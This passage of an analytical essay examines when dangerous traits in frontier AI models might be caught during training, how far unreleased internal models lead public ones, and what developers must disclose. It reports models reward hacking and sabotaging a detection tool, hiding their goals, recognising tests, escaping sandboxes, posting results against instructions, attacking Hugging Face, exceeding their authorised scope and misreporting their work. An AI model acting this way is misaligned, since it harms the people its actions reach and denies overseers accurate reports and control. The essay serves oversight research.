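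The last case was a deliberate experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. Anthropic published the study in November 2025. The researchers further trained a pre-trained model on documents that described ways to cheat at programming exercises. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because cheating would work on them. One trick was to make a program exit early so that the grading software recorded a pass.

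The model's scores on tests of quite different misbehaviour rose sharply at the point in training when it learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of cases. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its actual goals.

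Anthropic had made cheating easier to learn than usual, so the study doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. It does suggest that a rise in cheating is worth watching for, since it shows up in the training records without any special test for deception. A developer that noticed it could stop and examine the model before the wider misbehaviour was well established, but would have to act quickly because the two rose together.

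### The chance that a test falls inside a stage

All four cases depended on someone testing at the right time. A simple model gives a rough idea of how likely that is. Suppose a dangerous trait passes through a noticeable but still harmless stage that begins at some amount of compute and ends at w times that amount. Suppose also that the developer tests each time compute has grown by a factor of s. On a logarithmic scale, the stage has length log w and the tests are log s apart. If the stage is equally likely to begin anywhere between two tests, the chance that at least one test falls inside it is:

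P = log w / log s, or 1 if w is at least as large as s

For a stage that spans a doubling of compute, this gives log 2 / log 100, or 15%, when tests are 100× apart in compute, and log 2 / log 4, or 50%, when they are 4× apart.

| Span of the stage (w) | Tests 2× apart | Tests 4× apart | Tests 6× apart | Tests 100× apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 14% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 1.5× | 58% | 29% | 23% | 9% |
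| 2× | 100% | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| 4× | 100% | 100% | 77% | 30% |

Nobody knows what w is for a dangerous goal, so these are not forecasts. The public checkpoints suggest that w varies widely. In the sequence task, the model went from near-failure to success in less than one interval between Pythia checkpoints, and late in training that interval corresponds to a w of about 1.01. A slow improvement, like the one in writing instructions, spans a factor of ten or more.

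The formula assumes that a test run during the stage always works and takes no time. If it works only 60% of the time, the 50% in the table falls to 30%.

Using releases as the tests requires another assumption. The 100× column, about the size of an old GPT generation, treats a finished small model as if it were an early checkpoint of a large one. That may be roughly true of skills that depend mainly on total compute. But GPT-6 Astra very probably began from fresh weights, not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a stage could begin and end during Astra's training with no counterpart in Sol. Smaller steps between releases improve the odds of catching a stage, and the formula gives 63% for a stage that lasts one doubling of compute if releases are 3× apart. That improvement may not be real for traits that depend on the details of one training run.

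### Why post-training needs another axis

Olmo 3 shows how little post-training can add to a model's total compute. After the release, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose by more than 20 points, and its score on a mathematics competition rose by more than 5.

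If those GPUs were H100s running at the 5% to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the extra training used between 2e22 and 8e22 FLOP, or 2% to 8% of the compute in the model's first stage. With w between 1.02 and 1.08, tests spaced 4× apart would have a 1% to 6% chance of falling during those three weeks, and a smaller chance of falling during any shorter stage within them.

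Training steps or days are a better axis. If a stage lasts ℓ days and the developer tests every d days, the chance of a test during the stage is ℓ/d, again with a maximum of 1. Testing every ten weeks has a 30% chance of falling within a three-week stage, and weekly testing is certain to. Neither steps nor days are ideal, because a day of training on new tasks can change a model more than a week on familiar ones. It therefore also makes sense to test whenever the developer changes the data, the tasks or the grader.

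Saved checkpoints let developers find out afterward when a model changed during training. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when a skill appeared across 154 checkpoints. Starting from the finished model, they tested the middle checkpoint, discarded the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if the trait remains once it has appeared, and only after someone has found it in a later version. A developer can use it to trace where a problem came from, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks.

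### Must a dangerous goal show itself early?

The hope that a dangerous goal would be noticeable before it became harmful depends on four premises:

1. Training changes the weights in small steps.
2. Small changes in the weights lead to gradual changes in behaviour.
3. The first forms of the behaviour are clumsy.
4. Someone runs a test that detects them.

If all four hold, an observer who looks often enough will see the problem while it is still harmless.

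The first premise is nearly true by design, since each training step changes the weights very little. Developers also make large changes at once by starting new base models, averaging the weights of several models, or giving an existing model new tools and instructions. The premise still holds for the developer in these cases, because a new base model is itself trained in many small steps, and the developer can test a merged or newly equipped model before anyone uses it. It fails for someone who compares releases, because two releases with different base models aren't points on the same training path.

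The sequence-copying experiment is the main evidence against the second premise, and Anthropic's study of cheating adds to it. In a frontier run of 100 days, a jump that took about 0.7% of training, the same share as one late interval in Pythia, would last 17 hours. Defenders of the premise can reply that a broad ability consists of many narrow ones that don't all appear within the same 17 hours. The results on attack simulations support this reply, since models got progressively further through the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" before any finished it. The order that Liu and colleagues found also supports it. But both findings are about skills, and no comparable experiment has shown that a goal has components that appear in a regular order, so the reply is much weaker for goals than for hacking.

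The early version of Claude Opus 4 fits the third premise well, because it schemed often before it was capable enough to do much damage. In another model, the skill could easily come before the tendency. A model learns a lot about deception from human writing in pre-training, and reinforcement learning makes it a better planner before anything goes wrong with its goals. If an unwanted goal appears late in post-training, the model may already be competent at hiding it.

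Even competent misbehaviour may be rare at first, because reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common by rewarding attempts that include it. The early sign would then be rare misbehaviour rather than clumsy misbehaviour, which is much easier to spot. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs is practical for short questions but not for simulated attacks that use 100 million tokens each.

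The fourth premise looks weakest. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them, and the OpenAI run suggests that this recognition can grow during the same training that might produce a bad goal. Training can also remove only the visible part of a problem. In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training made the cheating model behave well in chat-style conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A developer that penalises every clumsy lie it finds could end up with a model that tells only lies that are harder to detect.

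Even an honest attempt to measure a model's capabilities can fail if the tester allows too few tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limit, and newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens. A developer that reuses last year's token budget may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated last year's. AISI caps its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and states that results under this cap understate what models can do.

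Early testing is the best reply to these objections. At the start of the OpenAI run, the model showed awareness of being tested in only 2% of cases, so its behaviour in tests probably predicted its behaviour elsewhere better than it did at the end. A developer can also keep some tests out of training, so that the model never learns to pass them, and can read the chain of thought while it still reflects the model's reasoning. All of this requires access to checkpoints. Outsiders have to look for early signs in the released model, which is the version least likely to show them because it has had its safety training, is at its most capable and may be at its most alert to tests.

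## Internal use before release, and models never released

Developers use models internally before releasing them and never release some models at all, which puts them ahead of what the public can examine. The size of that lead depends partly on dates that developers rarely publish.

### Four dates in the life of a model

People often confuse four different dates: the end of pre-training, the first internal use, the announcement and the start of public access. Before GPT-5.5 came out, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff to expect it within "weeks". He could have meant internal deployment, a limited preview or a full launch, as the news aggregator gentic.news pointed out.

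| Model | End of pre-training | First internal use | Announcement | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reportedly by August 2022 | Unknown | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unknown (training took place around January to April 2024) | Unknown | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None by late June 2026 (partners only) |
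| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | April 2026, as "Spud" | 23 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Unknown | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown (working on mathematics by 1 August 2026) | 1 August 2026 or earlier | From 3 September 2026, in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Late September 2026, as a shelved model | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown, but before release | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

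Even the dates in the table are less precise than they look. The report that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 may refer to pre-training alone. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier, without specifying which version. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the updated version of October 2024.

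The best-documented case of internal use is Mythos Preview. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, Anthropic first deployed a version internally on 24 February, exactly six weeks before the announcement.

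OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an initial period of restricted internal use but doesn't say when it began. Outsiders can tell only that a working version existed by 1 August, when the blogger Willison (2026) linked to mathematical results that OpenAI had obtained with "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI presented this work as an evaluation during development, so ordinary use by staff could have begun before or after it.

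GPT-4's seven-month delay is counted from the end of training and Mythos Preview's six-week delay from its first internal use, so the difference between them doesn't mean that delays have become much shorter. Mythos Preview also had no public release at the end of its six weeks.

### Turning a delay into a lead

A delay can be converted into a capability lead by multiplying it by the rate of progress:

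lead = r × d

Here r is the rate in points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and d is the delay in years. The table uses the recent rate of about 15 points a year. It also shows how much the time horizon would grow over the same delay if it doubled every four months.

| Delay | Lead in ECI points | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 33 days (1 August to GPT-6 Astra's release) | 1.4 | 1.2× |
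| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, internal use to announcement) | 1.7 | 1.3× |
| 4 months (Mythos Preview, internal use to late June) | 5 | 2× |
| 7 months (GPT-4, end of training to release) | 9 | 3.4× |

A lead of 1.7 points is smaller than most steps between flagship releases and would be hard to detect on the index. A lead of 9 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The seven-month row applies the recent rate of progress to GPT-4's delay. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and at that rate OpenAI's lead before GPT-4's release would have been only 3.5 points.

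The formula gives the average lead, but the actual lead rises and falls with each release. Suppose a developer releases a model every 75 days, each 3.1 points better than the last, and gives each one to its staff six weeks early. For the first 33 days after a release, staff and customers have the same best model. For the next 42 days, staff are 3.1 points ahead. The average lead is therefore 3.1 × 42/75, or 1.7 points, but a worst-case estimate should use the whole 3.1-point step to the next release.

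### When the conversion fails

The calculation assumes that staff have the finished model from the first day of internal use, but the developer may still be training it then. In cybersecurity, for example, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that staff used was about four months of progress behind the version Anthropic later gave its partners, so that version's scores overstate the lead staff had.

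A specialised model can be far ahead in one field and ordinary in others. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI had a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model kept trying and, in one test, found a way out after an hour. Such persistence might add little to a general capability score, so a model that leads by only two or three points could behave very differently from earlier models when something blocks it.

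The internal model may itself change the rate of progress. If staff use it to do research twice as fast, six weeks of internal use will bring twelve weeks' worth of progress, and the lead will grow from 1.7 points to 3.5. The same test showed a small sign of this. OpenAI's model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It devised a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Several later record entries built on the idea, and the record fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. This is a gain of about 5% on a very small model, and other ideas may have contributed, so it shows only that an unreleased model can improve training methods.

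Delaying a release doesn't always give a developer a lead, because the developer may also slow its own work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow both development and release until it had the right safeguards, possibly the first such commitment by a frontier developer over cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay added to OpenAI's lead over the public only to the extent that its research continued. Smaller runs did continue, so the added lead was somewhere between zero and what the formula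 gives.

### Models known from their mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for demonstrating an unreleased model because outsiders can check a proof without using the model. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former winners graded the proofs, and OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner not trained specifically for the contest. Prediction markets had put the chance of such a result in 2025 below 20%.

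OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks later, but that was not the olympiad model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) uses the two models to show that the best public model is not the best existing model. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison wrote that people at frontier companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". He added that the olympiad result was so recent that it had surprised many of his colleagues, so the public heard about it unusually early.

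More results from unreleased models followed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, OpenAI announced that the model it had trained for long tasks had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Astra's ten results in August, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, were on problems where the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade.

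The most important claim came on 8 September, five days after Astra's launch. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Later that month, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If so, the newest public model was well behind OpenAI's internal models in mathematics within weeks of its release.

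In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model got a result worth publishing on roughly 9% of the problems. OpenAI was working on releasing the model but gave no date.

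Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Once a person has confirmed that the Lean code states the right problem, a proof that passes the check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence about how the model found the proof. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI had not published the prompts or the amount of compute used on each problem.

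The number of failures also matters. Willison noted in August that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results but had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The October release improved on this by including the number of problems attempted.

Anthropic has also shown results from models that outsiders can't use or can't identify. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions work by an unreleased research version of Claude. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement didn't specify the version of Claude. Independent checks had not finished at that point. Even if the proof is correct, it won't show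 whether Anthropic's customers already have its best model for mathematics.

### Models known from their failures

A mathematical result reveals almost nothing about how a model behaves. For about two months, outsiders knew only that the model behind the Erdős result was strong at mathematics. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the model had also broken out of its restrictions during internal use. The company had paused access to it, then resumed limited access several weeks before the disclosure.

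During the speedrun, however, the model had posted its results publicly. OpenAI had told it to post them only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, built on the idea and credited the source. Outsiders were therefore using an unreleased model's work before they knew that the model had escaped its sandbox to submit it.

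OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added monitoring that looks at a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of those, the model tried to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI's account is candid, but outsiders can't check the severity ratings or how many incidents the company left out.

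The model that did most of the work in the July attack on Hugging Face became public in stages:

- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".
- On 28 July, OpenAI explained that this second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It had since deactivated and encrypted the model.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that called it Internal Model 1. The company had begun reinforcement learning on it and several other research models in May and June.

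For a week, then, a reader would have taken "pre-release" to mean that the model would be released to customers. The August report, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a few staff had used it. If "scale" refers to compute, an outsider who knew the model's training compute exactly would have had no reason to expect it to behave differently from Sol.

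According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from a test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. People with access saw the behaviour weeks before the serious harm, which is close to the situation in which an early warning should work, but they didn't act on it in time. Outsiders, who might have pressed the company to stop, learned of the warning three months later.

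OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, but in late September it announced that it was holding the model back. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

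GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 17 November. It tends to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the shelved model, but a comparison between the two public models can't show that. OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Sol's price with that of the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale, but it is weak evidence about the larger model.

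According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI was "deploying externally" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording is another hint about unreleased models, because it leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

### Will the lead grow?

Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, mainly because of competition. A model that can do the work of software engineers and researchers helps whoever uses it, so a company that sells access also helps its rivals. Google, for instance, already had an internal-only coding assistant trained on its own data in 2025. As models get better at research, keeping them private becomes more advantageous, and Delaney and Acharya think some important systems may never go on sale.

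Security is another reason for developers to delay a release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners and OpenAI slowed Astra because both models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Governments can add to the delay, and *Beware delaying public deployment* cites US restrictions on GPT-5.6 and export controls on Claude Fable as examples. Withholding a model also prevents competitors from using public access to distil it.

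Automated research could widen the gap even if developers waited no longer than they do now, because each week of internal use would produce more progress. The gap created by a given delay has already grown for other reasons. At the older rate of 6 points a year on the ECI, a four-month delay meant a gap of 2 points, while at 15 points a year it means a gap of 5.

Revenue is the strongest reason to release a model rather than keep it internal. Developers spend billions on chips, and a model used only inside the company earns nothing directly. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, described OpenAI as scrambling to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position has good reasons to start selling its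 best model quickly.

Holding a model back is also less useful when rivals are close. In September, Astra was about 2 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, or about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. If OpenAI had waited much longer than that, Anthropic could have taken the lead in public. Close competition also shortens how long a withheld ability stays private. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was about as good at cybersecurity as the early Mythos checkpoint, though not as good as the version Anthropic's partners had.

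Safety rules for internal use can narrow the lead as well. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research that didn't meet its new security requirements. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Unlike rules that apply only at release, these measures slow the company's own use of its models.

The public record can't settle the dispute. OpenAI kept its releases close together in 2026, which supports the view that competition will limit the delay. But it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic, so commercial pressure doesn't always lead to a release. No company appears to have withheld any of the unreleased models described above mainly to keep it from competitors. This is weak evidence against hoarding, because a company hoarding a model for that purpose would have little reason to publish its proofs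 or even mention it.

### When a delay reduces what the public knows

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's release can make things worse unless the developer also delays internal use and further development. The essay imagines a company that uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, which it then releases. If the successor is able to take over the world and wants to, the catastrophe happens after the release. But the successor's goals depend on the AI that built it, so a test just before release comes too late. By then the successor might be able to pass the test by appearing safe, and the company would be under intense pressure to release something so useful.

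A longer wait before release also leaves society less time to react. Independent researchers can't study the model, businesses and voters don't see what AI can now do, and the most powerful tools stay with a few people. The essay's example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see a very rapid series of improvements, while the public uses months-old models. According to the essay, releasing a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, probably loses most of the benefits of a public release.

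METR uses an example to show why public knowledge of internal models matters. If people know that a developer has a model that makes perfectly realistic fake photographs, they can be suitably distrustful of photographs, even if they can't use the model. If they don't know, anyone who misuses the model can fool them. This example weakens the case for early release, though, because the public needs only the information, and a developer could publish what an internal model can do, and how it has misbehaved, without giving anyone access. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret provides some security, since thieves can't target what they don't know about.

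The essay's author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term and, as Delaney and Acharya point out, gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tools. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that it speeds up AI research everywhere, because rivals can use or distil the model. Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author is unsure of the overall balance but argued in June that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

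The essay goes further in a footnote, suggesting that companies release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research internally. OpenAI's experience with its long-horizon model is a good argument against this. Tests before deployment missed the model's tendency to work around restrictions, which a small group of closely watched staff later discovered. If OpenAI had released the model publicly, thousands of customers would have run it, probably with less monitoring. The author replies that a company should first try a new model on work where mistakes matter less than in AI research. That could keep much of the benefit of a limited trial, but the developer would have to give up its most valuable use of the model for a while.

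## What developers must disclose, and what stays hidden

OpenAI decided when to tell the public that one of its unreleased models had escaped its sandbox, and how much to tell. California, New York and the European Union had already adopted rules in 2025 that limit that choice for developers. The rules require some reporting even on models that no customer can use, but most of those reports go to regulators as summaries and the public never sees them.

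### Reports required by law

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The table lists the main reporting duties of large developers, drawn mostly from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

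| Occasion | What the developer reports | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, California and New York | Transparency report with risk assessments | The public | Before release | Yes, with redactions |
| Internal use, California and New York | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | State regulator | Every three months | No |
| Serious incident, California and New York | Incident report | State regulator | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In California, only a yearly anonymised summary |
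| Release, EU | Model Report with detailed test results | EU regulator | When the model goes on the market | Not in full |
| Serious incident, EU | Incident report | EU regulator | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No |

The release reports add little to what the public already had. SB 53 requires them to include the model's intended uses, the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says an ordinary system card can satisfy the requirement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's training compute or its test results at earlier checkpoints.

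The summaries on internal use are newer and more relevant to the time between releases. In California, developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, and *SB 53* exempts such reports from the state's public records law. A developer can also propose another "reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months.

Three months is long compared with the periods of internal use seen in 2026. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If a six-week period starts at a random point in the quarter, it has a 46% chance (42/91) of including a reporting deadline. Otherwise, the regulator would first read about the model after the developer had announced it.

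Incident reports arrive faster, but only once something has gone wrong. From January 2027, the California office must also publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis. An incident in February could therefore stay out of the public record until the following January, and the report still wouldn't name the developer.

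The EU regulator can learn more about a released model, because the Model Report must describe how the developer has used it, including to build or test other models. The report can therefore reveal internal use after the fact. Under the AI Act, a provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 1e25 FLOP. It must keep a record of the model's training compute and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only the training summaries described earlier, with their open-ended size ranges. For a model that never goes on the market, Kwon and Casper find that the regulator mainly receives the developer's general safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level and contains no test results.

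### Three gaps for internal models

Kwon and Casper think these rules still resemble product law, which makes a company responsible for a finished product when it is sold. An internal model may never be sold, and they identify three ways it can escape oversight.

It is unclear which internal models the rules cover, a gap known as scope ambiguity. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. A developer could therefore describe the same coding agent as research or as part of its operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines the phrase. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how heavily staff rely on the output. Only a few people at OpenAI had used the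 research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a threshold based on the number of users would have missed it.

Another gap is static compliance, which means checking a system at fixed points while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may have quite different abilities, but if the developer judged each change too small to matter, it had nothing to report. The EU code tries to solve this by requiring lighter tests when training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools changes. But the developer still decides whether the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

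Developers still know more about their models than regulators do. A regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, and it may need to know a model's compute or capabilities to establish that it has the right to ask. New York makes large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register, but unlike New York, it protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Both states ask for summaries instead of the underlying test data, and neither has a way to check the summaries.

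Internal deployment does generate some outside signals, although Kwon and Casper write that it generates none. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies disclosed some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. But outsiders could discover those incidents because the models had reached systems outside the company. They would have no such evidence if a model sabotaged research inside its developer's network.

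California has also tried to compel disclosure. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and sued in November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoena as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted emails with outsiders. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says its effort to investigate was extensive and transparent. No court has tested either account.

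### What developers publish by choice

Some of the most useful information about internal models comes from documents that no law requires. Anthropic's Risk Reports are one example, but outside readers often can't check their reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but other readers had only the company's summary.

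Publication terms affect how far readers can rely on an outside evaluation. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had more freedom to publish in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared, but METR says they had no editorial control.

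In late November 2026, OpenAI published pre-training results for models from GPT-3.5 to its newest, a series outsiders had not had before. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text held out from training, in this case OpenAI's own codebase. Lower scores are better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

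These figures help show whether pre-training itself improved between releases, which chip counts couldn't. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Pre-training then improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. That gap is direct evidence from the developer that it had a stronger base model than any it sold.

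The series has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Reasoning training makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so the measure misses most of what changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with older models if the company didn't correct for it. Thezvi also mentions philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. The post also doesn't give the scaling-law constants outsiders would need to convert a fall in loss into a rise in effective compute.

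Pachocki wants developers to agree on perplexity limits that they won't cross until they can monitor models better. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and wants shared safety standards to be ready by the time developers first use such models. That would make the standards due at first internal use instead of at release. He proposed no date and no specific first limit.

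### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed agreements with evaluators, on quite different terms.

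Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

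The rule on architecture could keep METR from learning a model's parameter count, which would make compute harder to estimate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Other organisations get less access. SecureBio, for example, reviews only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

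OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, cover four organisations. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms:

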